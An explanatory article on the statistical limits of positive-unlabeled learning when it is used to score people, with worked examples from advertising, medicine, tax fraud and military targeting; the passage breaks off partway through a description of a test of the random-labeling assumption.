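# Guilt by resemblance: the statistical limits of positive-unlabeled learning on people

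## What it means to score people by resemblance to known cases

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is a form of machine learning that trains a program to recognize members of a group without showing it any confirmed non-members. The program learns from a list of known members and a much larger set of people whose status nobody has recorded. Bekker and Davis (2020) trace the term to the early 2000s in their survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Companies use PU learning or similar methods to choose audiences for advertisements, researchers have tried it on undiagnosed disease and tax fraud, and an Israeli intelligence officer has described using it to look for militants. Each of these systems gives every person a score, and a high score means the person resembles the people on the list.

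### Known cases and the unlabeled pool

A *known case* is someone whom a doctor, an auditor or an intelligence officer has already marked as belonging to the group being sought. The *unlabeled pool* is everyone else. Most people in the pool do not belong to the group, but a few are members whom nobody has noticed. Machine-learning papers call the known cases "labeled positives", where "positive" means "belongs to the group", whether that group is cancer patients or buyers of heat pumps. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier, a program that sorts people into members and non-members, from these two sets alone.

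Bekker and Davis illustrate the set-up with four imaginary patients, each described by age, family history and a few symptoms. Two of them, aged 63 and 34, have diabetes. An ordinary training set would give the true status of all four. In the positive-unlabeled version, only the 63-year-old is labeled, and the 34-year-old is unlabeled, like the two patients without the disease. A person can lack a label either because she does not belong to the group or because the labeling process missed her.

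The unlabeled people in PU learning can include positives. If they were all negative, there would be nobody left to find. This is easy to forget: the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch, in a critical account of the Israeli military's digital tools, describes PU training data as "labeled (positive) and unlabeled (negative) data", which mistakenly equates unlabeled with negative.

Nobody collects confirmed non-members, mostly because institutions keep no record of what they fail to find. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019) note in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning* that observing a phenomenon usually guarantees that it is there, while a lack of observations does not show that it is absent. When a doctor considers a disease and rejects it, the rejection often never enters the record, as Sycz, Dabrowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Ensemble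 Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis*, and assembling a reliable group of disease-free patients would take a long and error-prone review of charts. Tax offices can confirm fraud only where they investigate, and they may put investigations off for lack of time and resources, as Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) note in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*. A security service opens a file on someone because it suspects him. It has no reason to investigate a person it doesn't suspect just to confirm that he belongs to no armed group, and the finding would hold only until he joined one.

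The unlabeled pool can contain many members of the class being sought. UK Biobank, a British research project, provides rare evidence of this because it tested its volunteers' blood at enrollment whether or not a doctor had asked for a test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of the people whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, 19% had no record of diabetes. The figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anemia. Not all of these people were missed cases, because a single abnormal reading is not a diagnosis and a clinician may reasonably decide not to act on a borderline value. But anyone who assumed that people with no recorded condition were healthy would have misjudged many of the 4,694 participants who had anemia-range blood and no record of anemia.

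### From a list to an action

Most systems of this kind go through the same six steps. Advertising shows them most openly, because the platforms publish their instructions.

1. Someone draws up the list of known cases. An advertiser who uses Facebook's *Lookalike Audiences* starts from a "seed" of at least 100 people, for instance existing customers.
2. The system gathers features, the recorded facts about each person. Sycz and colleagues worked mainly from summaries of routine blood counts. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records*, began with 159,049 possible features per patient, of which 1,302 proved informative.
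3. A classifier turns the features into a score for each person in the pool.
4. The system sorts the pool by score.
5. Somebody sets a threshold. Facebook's narrower option takes the 1% of people in a country who are most similar to the seed, and its broader one takes 5%.
6. Somebody acts on the people above the threshold. In advertising, they see the ad.

Scoring people by resemblance assumes that people with similar features will behave alike. *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation* (2023) identifies this as the assumption underlying this kind of advertising. Facebook's threshold is a share of a country's population, which an advertiser can choose without knowing how many likely customers the country has. There is always a top 1%, whether or not anyone in it wants the product. Similarly, a ranking of suspected militants that flags a fixed share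 of people will flag that share even in a town with no militants.

The uses differ mainly in what happens at the last step. Advertisers look for strangers who resemble their customers. In medicine, Sycz and colleagues trained models on 67 confirmed patients with primary myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer, and 110,000 unlabeled patients from ten Polish hospitals, to find people who should see a hematologist. In *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) ranked firms in part of the Greek energy market after training on the few frauds that audits had confirmed. In February 2023, an officer of Israel's signals-intelligence unit presented a tool "for finding new terrorists." Human Rights Watch identifies PU learning as the technique behind it and believes the tool is Lavender, a system that rates residents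 of Gaza, or something built on the same technology.

An error in advertising does almost no harm, such as showing someone an offer for a strategy game he will never play. Some lists are too revealing even for advertising, and in September 2025 Meta began to block audiences that suggest a health condition such as diabetes. An error in medicine leads to a clinic visit and some worry. Sycz and colleagues report that their best approach identified five confirmed patients among 150 unlabeled ones. At that rate, a hospital would call in thirty people to find one, which may be justified for a cancer that doctors often catch late. An honest firm that scores high has to undergo an audit.

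The clinic visit and the audit also expose the system's mistake. An air strike kills the person wrongly picked out, perhaps with others near him, without revealing whether he belonged to the group.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a program screens 100 patients, of whom 20 have a disease and 80 do not. It flags 30 patients, 18 of whom have the disease.

*Prevalence* is the share of the population that belongs to the group sought, here 20 of 100 patients, or 20%. *Recall* is the share of members whom the system flags, here 18 of the 20 ill patients, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, here 12 of the 80 healthy patients, or 15%. "Innocent" means only "not a member". *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are members, here 18 of 30, or 60%.

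People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, and the errors can be large. The 12 healthy patients who were flagged are 15% of all healthy patients but 40% of all flagged patients. Someone who hears "a 15% false positive rate" and concludes that 85% of the flags are right has overstated the precision, which is 60%, by 25 percentage points.

A system's probabilities are *calibrated* when, among people given probability *p*, a share *p* are members. Since 18 of the 30 flagged patients are ill, the program is calibrated for that group if it gives each of them a probability of 60%. If it gave each of them 90% instead, its recall and precision would not change, because the same people would be flagged, but the probability would be too high.

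### An invented population

In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 1,000 belong to an armed group. The security service has identified 200 of these members and put them on its list.

| | On the known list | In the unlabeled pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True members | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Innocent people | 0 | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

The prevalence is 0.1%, or one adult in a thousand. It is slightly lower in the pool, about one in 1,250, because the service has already found a fifth of the members. Zavitsanos and Paliouras observe that most PU research has assumed groups of roughly similar size, although in many real problems the group sought is much smaller. Overall accuracy is a useless measure for this population, because a program that classified everyone in the pool as a non-member would be right about more than 99.9% of them and find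 none of the 800 members.

The table makes the problem easier than it is in reality, because everyone on the list belongs there and the table gives the true number of members. A real security service could fill in only the bottom row, by counting its own list and the population. Those two totals would be the same if the group had 400 members or 10,000.

### Three separate questions

Disputes about a scoring system often go wrong because the parties are answering different questions. There are at least three:

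- Does the ranking carry information?
- Is the number attached to a person right?
- Does that number justify an act?

A ranking is informative if hidden members tend to rank higher than innocent people. Suppose the top tenth of the pool in the invented population, about 100,000 people, contained 600 of the 800 hidden members. A random ranking would be expected to put 80 there. The ranking would therefore be informative, but more than 99% of the people in that top tenth would still be innocent.

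Bourazas and colleagues have some evidence of this sort for their Greek firms. Of the six firms their model ranked highest, the tax authority had already independently reinspected two and found both noncompliant. It chose the other four for inspection after seeing the model's results. The two confirmed cases are encouraging, but they are too few to show how far down the list the model would remain accurate.

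A system can rank people correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. In the invented example, the correct average probability for people in the top tenth is 0.6%. A system that gave them 60% would be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but it could still put everyone in the right order. Bourazas and colleagues show how missed cases can cause this. If audits are equally likely to miss every fraudulent firm, then for a given pattern of underlying risk, the missed cases multiply all the scores by the same factor, which makes them poorly calibrated without changing their order.

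Checking whether the estimated probabilities are right requires establishing the true status of some of the people scored, as Kumar and colleagues did. In the records of 1.33 million US veterans, 1.85% had a diagnostic code for self-harm, and a PU algorithm gave an estimate of 10.46% for the true share. Four reviewers then read the charts of 97 veterans who had no such code, one from each one-percent step of estimated probability between 1% and 97%. If the probabilities had been right, about 48 of the charts should have contained evidence of self-harm, but the reviewers found it in 39. That shortfall is roughly twice what chance would typically produce in so small a sample. When the team adjusted the probabilities to fit, the estimated share fell to 7.91%. This result doesn't count against the algorithm's ranking of the veterans, which may still have been perfectly good.

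Whether a probability is high enough to justify acting depends on the action. At the rate Sycz and colleagues report, a flagged patient has about a 3% chance of confirmed myelofibrosis. That is ample reason for another blood test, but not for starting chemotherapy. Human Rights Watch argues similarly when it accepts that inference from patterns in data may work for recommending television series but rejects PU learning as a basis for choosing military targets. It also disputes the quality of the data, but part of its case is that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian, and better calibration would not answer that objection.

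## How a score is learned from known cases and an unlabeled pool

The simplest way to score people by resemblance is to average the known cases and measure how far each person is from that average. Suppose the 200 known cases in the invented territory average 29 years of age, four phone changes last year and twelve calls a week after midnight. A program rescales the three features so that they count about equally, then adds up each person's differences from the average. A 30-year-old who changed phones three times and often calls after midnight ends up close to the average, while a 70-year-old who has had the same phone for years ends up far from it.

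This method ignores the unlabeled pool, so it can't account for how common a feature is. If every known case rides a motorcycle, riding one brings a person closer to the average known case, even in a territory where nearly every adult rides one. Comparing the known cases with the pool would show that riding a motorcycle is useless as evidence, while changing phones often may be useful.

Learning theory gives a stronger reason to use the pool. Some rules work like a points system, in which each feature adds or subtracts points and the rule flags everyone above a cut-off. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition a class of rules must meet to be learnable from known cases alone. Points systems with two or more features don't meet it, so no number of known cases guarantees a low error rate in every population. With a large enough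 unlabeled sample as well, a finite number of known cases is enough for that guarantee, provided that they are a random sample of the members and that some points system separates members from non-members perfectly.

### From the chance of being listed to the chance of membership

The usual way to use the pool is to train an ordinary classifier to tell the people on the list from everyone else. The classifier estimates the chance that someone with given features is on the list. The security service already knows who is on its list and wants to know the chance that someone is a member. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) showed how to convert the first probability into the second.

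Here *x* denotes a person's features, *y* = 1 if she is a member, and *s* = 1 if she is on the known list. The derivation assumes that the known cases are *selected completely at random* (SCAR), meaning that every member has the same chance of being on the list, whatever her features. This chance is called the label frequency, *c*. Doctors and police rarely find cases this evenly, but the assumption simplifies the algebra.

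1. Only members are on the list. The chance of being on it is therefore the chance of being a member and being on it: Pr(s=1|x) = Pr(y=1 and s=1|x).
2. That joint chance is the chance of being a member, multiplied by the chance that a member with those features is on the list: Pr(y=1|x) · Pr(s=1|y=1, x).
3. Under SCAR the second factor is *c* for everyone, so Pr(s=1|x) = c · Pr(y=1|x).

Dividing the classifier's output by *c* gives the probability of membership.

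Suppose the classifier finds that people with a certain set of features have a 5% chance of being on the list. If the group has 1,000 members, the 200 names on the list are a fifth of it, so *c* is 0.2. The probability that someone with those features belongs to the group is then 5% divided by 0.2, or 25%. If the group has 2,000 members, *c* is 0.1 and the probability is 50%. If it has 4,000, *c* is 0.05 and the probability is 100%. The 200 names, the million records and the classifier's output of 5% are the same in all three cases.

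These figures include the five people already on the list. The probability is a little lower for the other 95. For example, if the group has 1,000 members, 25 of the 100 people belong to it. Five of those are already known, so 20 of the other 95 are members.

| True members | Label frequency *c* | Probability for everyone with these features | Probability for those not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
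| 1,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 50% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

The group has at least 200 members, the people on the list, and at most 4,000, because a probability can't exceed 100%. If it has exactly 200, nobody outside the list belongs to it. So even if SCAR holds, the data are consistent with any probability from 0 to 100% that an unlisted person with these features belongs to the group.

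As with the Greek firms, the ranking doesn't depend on *c*, because dividing every output by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The service needs to know *c* only when it wants to flag everyone above a given probability. To flag people who are more likely than not to be members, it must set the cut-off on the classifier's output at half of *c*. A person with an output of 5% would be flagged if the group has 4,000 members, which puts the cut-off at 2.5%, but not if it has 1,000, which puts it at 10%.

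Elkan and Noto estimated *c* by averaging the classifier's output over known cases held out of training. This works if no innocent person looks like a member, which is a strong assumption about a human population. They tested the approach on proteins, using 2,453 records from a specialized database as the known cases and 4,906 records from a general one as the pool. They had already found 348 hidden members in the pool by hand. A classifier trained on all the true labels labeled 96.0% of the records correctly. One trained on the known cases and the pool, with its output divided by the estimate of *c*, labeled 95.0% correctly.

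They also refined the method by entering each unlabeled record in the training data twice, once as a member and once as a non-member, weighted by the probability of each. An unlisted person from the first row of the table would count as 0.21 of a member and 0.79 of a non-member. The refinement brought the accuracy to 95.7%. But the proteins were an easy case, because the list already held 88% of the members and hidden members made up 7% of the pool. In the invented territory, those figures are 20% and 0.08%.

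### Picking out reliable negatives

Two-step methods avoid the need for *c* by creating the class that is missing. They search the pool for people who look so unlike the known cases that they are almost certainly innocent, and then train a classifier on the known cases and these "reliable negatives". Bekker and Davis describe more than a dozen ways of doing the first step. One of them uses "spies":

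1. Move some of the known cases, say 30 of the 200, into the pool.
2. Train a simple classifier that treats everyone in the pool as a non-member.
3. Find the lowest score that any of the 30 spies receives. Everyone in the pool who scores below it becomes a reliable negative.
4. Train a new classifier on the known cases and the reliable negatives.

Another version computes an average profile for the known cases and one for the pool, and treats the people closer to the pool's profile as reliable negatives. Some methods then repeat the second step. They add everyone the new classifier rejects to the negatives and train again, stopping once the classifier rejects more than 5% of the known cases.

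All of this assumes that hidden members resemble the known ones and that innocent people look very different. Bekker and Davis favor two-step methods when the two groups are far apart, because these methods are less sensitive than other methods to a list that is not a random sample. They expect methods that exploit SCAR to work better when the groups are close together.

The first step selects reliable negatives badly when members and non-members look alike, as they often do. A taxi driver who works nights and goes through a lot of phones may look too much like a known case to be selected, so the final classifier has no example of an innocent person like him to learn from. The method may also put a member who looks like none of the known cases among the reliable negatives, and the classifier then learns to classify others like him as negative. A short list of known cases makes matters worse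 because it provides few spies. The cut-off depends on the lowest-scoring spy, and with so few, that score is largely a matter of luck.

### Estimating errors without confirmed non-members

A third family of methods keeps the whole pool and changes what training minimizes. Training normally reduces the *risk*, the average penalty for wrong answers. If every mistake carries a penalty of one point, the risk is the error rate. The risk has two parts, one from members the program misses and one from innocent people it flags. Measuring the second part seems to require a sample of confirmed innocents.

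Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues found a way round this, which Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, explain and then repair. First count every flag in the population as a mistake. This overcounts, because some of the flags are correct. Under SCAR, however, the known cases reveal what share of members the program flags, and multiplying that share by the prevalence α gives the number of correct flags to subtract. The formula is

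risk = α·P⁺ + (U⁻ − α·P⁻)

P⁺ is the average penalty on the known cases when the right answer is "member". P⁻ is the average penalty on the same people if the right answer were "non-member", and U⁻ is that average over the whole population. The part in brackets estimates the harm done to innocent people, even though none of them has been identified.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 belong to the group being sought, so α is 10%. Of those 100 members, 20 are known. One program flags 80% of both the known and the hidden members, along with 30 innocent people. A second program has memorized the 20 known cases and flags only them.

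| | Program that generalizes | Program that memorized the list |
|---|---|---|
| α·P⁺ (missed members) | 2% | 0% |
| U⁻ (all flags) | 11% | 2% |
| α·P⁻ (flags judged correct) | 8% | 10% |
| Estimated error rate | 5% | −8% |
| True error rate | 5% | 8% |

The formula is exactly right for the first program but gives an impossible negative number for the second. The second program flags all the known cases, so the formula counts all 100 members as flagged, although the program flagged only 20 people in total. A simple model can't easily flag only the known cases, because any rule that catches all 20 will also catch others like them. A flexible model, such as a large neural network, can memorize the 20 individually, and training pushes it to do so because that keeps lowering the estimate. With some penalties, the estimate has no lower limit.

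Kiryo and colleagues replace the part in brackets with zero whenever it turns negative. This alone would not rule out the second program, because its estimated error would rise from −8% to 0%, still lower than the first program's 5%. The protection comes from the training algorithm, which works through the data in small batches. When the bracketed part falls below zero for a batch, the algorithm adjusts the model in the opposite direction to push the figure back up.

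In one demonstration, they trained a network to recognize even handwritten digits from 100 labeled examples and 59,900 unlabeled ones. With the original formula, the estimated risk fell below zero while performance on new digits got worse. Performance did not get worse with the correction. In four larger tests, each with 1,000 labeled positives, they compared the corrected method with an ordinary classifier trained on a limited number of true negatives. The corrected method did better in three tests and matched the classifier in the fourth.

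The user has to supply α, so Kiryo and colleagues also tested the method with values up to 20% too low or too high. Values that were too low did more harm. On some of the data, a value slightly above the truth gave the best results, perhaps because it triggers the correction more often. The prevalence in their four tests was between 40% and 50%, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform on groups that make up a thousandth of the population.

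### Rare groups and pretrained models

Zavitsanos and Paliouras adapted the corrected formula to rarer groups by changing the penalty to *focal loss*, which greatly reduces the penalty for cases the model already gets right, so that the hard ones have more influence on training. At the setting they used, focal loss multiplies the usual penalty by 0.001 for a member to whom the model gives a 90% probability, and by 0.73 for a member at 10%.

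They compared methods on 14 public datasets in which members made up between 1% and 14% of the records. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. On these data, a random ranking would score about 0.06 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The figures below are for tree-based classifiers when a random quarter of the members were labeled.

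| Method | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the pool treated as a non-member | 0.22 |
| Original risk formula | 0.37 |
| Non-negative correction | 0.43 |
| Two-step method with anomaly detection | 0.46 |
| Non-negative correction with focal loss | 0.52 |
| Random forest designed for rare positives | 0.52 |
| All true labels available | 0.65 |

The first row shows a limit of Elkan and Noto's result. When labels are missing at random, as they were here, treating the pool as non-members should leave the ranking intact, but the ranking was poor. That result applies to a classifier that has accurately learned the chance of being listed. The smallest group had about 16 members, which left the program about three known cases to learn from, and a flexible classifier can easily fit chance features of so few cases.

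The choice of classifier mattered even more than the choice of formula. The non-negative correction scored 0.43 with boosted trees and 0.12 with a neural network. The focal-loss method did only slightly worse when given the wrong prevalence, even a value four times too high. Guessing too low was worse than guessing too high, as in the experiments of Kiryo and colleagues. These results concern rankings, however, and Zavitsanos and Paliouras acknowledge that focal loss can make a classifier overconfident or underconfident, so it may improve the ranking while making the probabilities less accurate.

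They also tried the method on 47,086 annual reports by American companies, about 1% of which contained a misstatement. To imitate real conditions, they hid the roughly 40% of misstatements in the training years that had not yet come to light. For each year, they checked as many top-ranked reports as there were misstatements. With the focal-loss method, 19.95% of the reports checked contained a misstatement, against 17.63% with the best earlier system, which had treated unlabeled reports as sound. The focal-loss method did about twenty times better than picking reports at random, but about four out of five of its picks were still wrong. The group in the invented territory is ten times rarer than the misstatements in these reports.

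Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, pretrained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on artificial datasets whose true labels they knew. The model takes a list of known cases and an unlabeled pool as a single input and returns a probability for everyone in the pool, with no further training for each new task. On 20 tasks made from real data, it ranked a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member 88.2% of the time on average, compared with 84.1% for the best of four conventional methods.

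The model's speed and convenience are useful to someone with many small problems, but it was not trained or tested on searches for a rare group. Members made up about half of the pool in the tests and never less than 10% in training. The model handles at most 20 features, and its artificial training data assume SCAR. It also gives no estimate of the prevalence, which Liu and colleagues recognize as a limitation wherever a decision depends on a calibrated threshold.

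### How many known cases are enough

The computer scientist Bing Liu and colleagues proved in 2002 that a certain number of known cases guarantees a low error rate. Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026), in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, restate the theorem. It assumes SCAR and also that some rule in the class under consideration is perfect. The program takes all the rules that flag every known case and picks the one that flags the fewest people in the unlabeled sample. It then needs at least

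M · (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

known cases, and as many unlabeled people. Here ε is the largest acceptable error rate, as a share of the whole population, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The complexity *d* is the largest number of people whom rules of this class can divide into flagged and unflagged in every possible way. For a points system with nine features it is 10. M is a constant above 1 that the theorem leaves unspecified.

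With *d* = 10, δ = 5% and M set to 1, which is too generous, the formula gives these numbers:

| Acceptable error rate ε | People misclassified per million | Known cases required |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 260 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 72,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 951,000 |

Flagging nobody in the invented territory gives an error rate of 0.1%, so a useful program needs a much lower one. Under the formula, an error rate of 0.01% requires 951,000 known cases, but the group has only 1,000 members.

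The bound guarantees success with that many known cases, but a program may succeed with far fewer. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, proved that no method can do much better in the worst possible population. A population in which the group is rare is easier. Known cases come only from the members, so by the first row of the table, about 260 of them, again times a constant, ensure that any points system that flags them all also flags at least 90% of the members. The perfect rule flags 1,000 people. If the program can compare rules on the entire population, the rule it picks flags no more than 1,000 people, at least 900 of them members. It therefore flags at most 100 innocent people.

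That argument requires a perfect rule, and among people there may be none. If 25 of 100 people with the same recorded features are members, no rule based on those features can separate them from the other 75. Mansouri and Ben-David show that when no perfect rule exists, the number of known cases must, in the worst case, grow with d/ε², even if the prevalence is known. At an ε of 0.01% above the best achievable error, that means on the order of a billion known cases.

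If the prevalence is unknown as well, no amount of data guarantees a result close to the best rule in the class. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that a program can come within a certain multiple of the best rule's error rate, and that no method can guarantee a smaller multiple. The multiple is the larger group's share of the population divided by the smaller group's. It is 1 when half the population are members and 999 when the prevalence is 0.1%. At that lower prevalence, if the best rule were wrong about 100 people in a million, the program could be wrong about nearly 100,000 and still meet the guarantee, while flagging nobody would produce only 1,000 errors.

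## When the known cases are not a random sample

Much of the theory so far assumes that the known cases are a random sample of the members, but when the cases are people, they almost never are. A security service learns of a member because it was already watching his street, a neighbor informed on him, the police arrested him for something else, or he was careless with his phone. A member who lives somewhere quiet and makes no mistakes stays in the unlabeled pool.

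Medicine and computer security have the same problem. Bekker and Davis point out that a sick person's chance of seeing a doctor depends on how severe her symptoms are and on her socioeconomic status. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues note in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (2022) that people with health insurance are more likely to be diagnosed. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues observe in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) that blocklists tend to contain the widely known types of malicious activity.

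### The labeling propensity

The *labeling propensity*, written e(x), is the chance that a member with features x is on the known list. If a service has found 90 of the 100 members who own motorcycles, e(x) is 90% for motorcycle owners. SCAR is the special case in which e(x) equals the label frequency c for everyone. In general,

f_listed(x) = (e(x)/c) · f_members(x)

Here f_members(x) is the share of all members who have features x, and f_listed(x) is the share of known cases who do. If the service finds members who own motorcycles at twice the average rate, motorcycle owners are twice as common on the list of known cases as in the group. A classifier has only the list to learn from, so it learns which members tend to get caught as well as who is likely to be a member.

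### Two worlds with the same data

In the invented territory, 10,000 of the million adults often change phones. Of the 200 known cases, 180 are among those 10,000 and 20 are among the other 990,000. This time the service knows that the group has 1,000 members, so it can calculate c as 200/1,000, or 0.2.

Under SCAR, the 180 phone-changers on the list are a fifth of all members who change phones, so there must be 900 such members, or 9% of all phone-changers. But the service may find members mainly by monitoring phone sales, catching 90% of the members who change phones and 2.5% of those who don't. In that case, only 200 phone-changers are members, and the other 800 members don't change phones.

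| | Even detection | Uneven detection |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity of members who change phones | 20% | 90% |
| Propensity of other members | 20% | 2.5% |
| Members among the 10,000 phone-changers | 900 (9%) | 200 (2%) |
| Members among the other 990,000 | 100 (0.01%) | 800 (0.08%) |
| Hidden members among the 9,820 unlisted phone-changers | 720 (7.3%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Hidden members among everyone else | 80 | 780 |

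Both worlds produce the same 200 names and the same pool, so more data of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Knowing the prevalence would not help either, because it is 0.1% in both. If the service investigated every unlisted phone-changer, it would find 720 members in the world with even detection and 20 in the other. In both cases it would also investigate at least 9,100 innocent people.

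Even with uneven detection, unlisted phone-changers are still more likely to be members than other unlisted people, so the classifier's ranking is still correct. But if the service caught slightly more of the members who change phones, above about 96%, fewer than eight would remain unlisted. The unlisted phone-changers would then be less likely to be members than other unlisted people, but the classifier would still rank them highest.

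### Assumptions that rescue the ranking or the probability

Most attempts to correct a biased list assume that its members were *selected at random* (SAR), a weaker assumption than SCAR that Bekker and Davis (2018) set out in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*. Under SAR, a member's chance of being listed may depend only on the recorded features. A list biased toward people who change phones satisfies SAR if the service records phone changes. A list built from an informer's tips about his old schoolmates satisfies SAR only if the records show who went to that school. If they don't, Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, consider modeling impossible unless the missing information becomes available.

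SAR alone does not supply a correction. A person's chance of being on the list is e(x) multiplied by the probability of membership, and the classifier estimates only the product. For phone-changers the product is 1.8%, which could be 20% of 9% or 90% of 2%. Gerych and colleagues show that infinitely many pairs fit any such data. One of them sets e(x) to 100% for everyone, meaning the list is complete and the whole pool is innocent. The propensity is not *identifiable*, so even unlimited data would not determine its value without further assumptions.

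Fengxiang He and colleagues proposed the *probabilistic gap* assumption in 2018. The gap is the share of people with given features who are members, minus the share who are not. They assumed that propensity, a member's chance of being listed, rises with this gap, so the obvious cases get onto the list first. For example, a doctor diagnoses the patient with textbook symptoms before the one whose symptoms could be something else.

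If this is true, the people most likely to be members are also the most likely to be listed, so the classifier ranks the population correctly, but the membership probabilities remain unknown. Gerych and colleagues show how to build alternative sets of probabilities that all keep the same order. For a person with a 5% chance of being on the list, one alternative gives a 22% chance of membership and a 22% propensity, while another gives 37% and 14%.

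The assumption that known cases are a random sample is plausible for doctors, but less so for a service that chooses where to look. Suppose 0.05% of the people in a heavily watched district are members, and the service catches 80% of them. In an unwatched district, 0.2% are members, and the service catches 10% of them. Known members then make up 0.04% of people in the watched district and 0.02% in the unwatched one, so the classifier gives the watched residents twice the score, although they are a quarter as likely to be members.

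Recovering the probability takes something stronger. Gerych and colleagues prove that two sets of conditions are enough:

- The recorded features settle who is a member. A single known case then proves that everyone with exactly the same features belongs to the group, and the share of them on the list is the propensity.
- Propensity is proportional to the probability of membership, and some set of features makes membership certain. The people with those features have the highest chance of being listed, which reveals the constant of proportionality.

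Neither suits the invented territory, where changing phones does not prove membership. The method based on proportionality would treat all 10,000 phone-changers as certain members, and about 33,000 other people as members too, although the territory has only 1,000 members.

Choosing the wrong condition can also lead to more errors on real data. Gerych and colleagues took a standard set of census records, made the two classes overlap, and labeled members in proportion to how typical they were. The method designed for this situation misclassified 25% of the records. The method that assumes the features fully determine the class misclassified 75%, which is worse than tossing a coin. When they left the classes as they were and made the propensities arbitrary, the first method misclassified 40% and the second 35%.

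Bekker and Davis instead assume that propensity depends on only a few known features. The service can then divide the population by those features and treat each part as a separate SCAR problem. Each part must also include some people who are certainly members. Suppose that after the service has drawn up its list, a video surfaces showing 50 members in uniform, 10 of whom are phone-changers. If 9 of the 10 and 1 of the other 40 were already on the list, the propensities are about 90% for phone-changers and 2.5% for the others, provided that the people in the video were as easy to catch as other members of their part. One name out of 40 is too little to estimate the second propensity precisely, but it is enough to rule out the world with even detection.

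A fourth possibility is to assume the shape of the curves. A logistic curve turns a points total into a probability. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) shows that if membership and propensity both follow logistic curves with different parameters, the data identify the parameters. However, the chance of being listed is the product of the two curves, which stays the same if they are swapped, so the analyst needs some outside reason for deciding which curve describes belonging and which describes getting caught.

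| What holds for the labeling propensity | Is the ranking of the population right? | Can the data give the probability? |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every member (SCAR) | Yes | Yes, if the prevalence is known |
| Rises with the probability of membership | Yes | No, even if the prevalence is known |
| Proportional to that probability, and some features prove membership | Yes | Yes |
| Depends on a few known features, with certain members in each part | Yes, after correction | Yes |
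| Any function of the recorded features, known | Yes, after correction | Yes |
| Any function of the recorded features, unknown | Not necessarily | No |

### Weighting the known cases

Sometimes the propensity is known, for instance when a hospital has a protocol for deciding whom to test. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, show how to use known propensities. A known case with propensity e stands for 1/e members, of whom all but one are probably still in the pool. The program therefore counts each known case 1/e times as a member and subtracts 1/e − 1 from the count of non-members.

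With uneven detection, each phone-changer on the list counts as 1.11 members, for a total of 200. Each of the other 20 known cases counts as 40 members and removes 39 people from the non-members, so together they count as 800 members and remove the 780 hidden ones from the non-members. The classifier then gives the right answers, 2% and 0.08%, even though no one has found a hidden member. *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022) points out that the method needs propensities only for the known cases, so the service would need to supply 200 figures rather than a million.

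The weakness is that 20 names now represent 800 people. If the service had happened to catch 15 or 25 of them, the estimate would have been 600 or 1,000. A wrong propensity distorts the estimate more. If the service mistook the 2.5% for 1%, each name would represent 100 members and the estimate would be 2,000. Bekker and colleagues likewise expect that underestimating the propensity will make the model classify too many people as members.

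When the propensities are unknown, their program estimates them together with membership. It starts with a rough classifier, computes each unlisted person's probability of membership, retrains the classifier and a model of propensity on those probabilities, and repeats until the results settle. They tested it on eight public datasets, adding four artificial features that determined the labeling. On average across the datasets, it ranked records significantly better than two methods that assume SCAR, and better than a classifier that treats the whole pool as non-members.

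That simple classifier sometimes beat the SCAR methods. A SCAR method is designed to flag the right number of people, so if a biased list leads it to pick the wrong ones, it both misses members and flags innocent people. The simple classifier mostly misses members. So correcting a biased list as though it were random can be worse for the people being scored than not correcting it.

Bekker and colleagues tested the new program under favorable conditions. They specified which features governed the labeling, the propensities ran from 20% to 80%, and members made up at least 11% of every dataset. Gerych and colleagues object that a program of this kind searches for whatever explains the data best, and wrong propensities can do so as well as the true ones.

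### Testing whether a list is random

Teisseyre and colleagues devised a statistical test of SCAR. The user supplies the prevalence, and the test proceeds as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the known cases from the pool.
2. Add the highest-scoring people in the pool to the known cases until the set is as large as the whole group should be. This set stands in for the members.
3. Draw 300 artificial lists from the set at random, each about as long as the real one.
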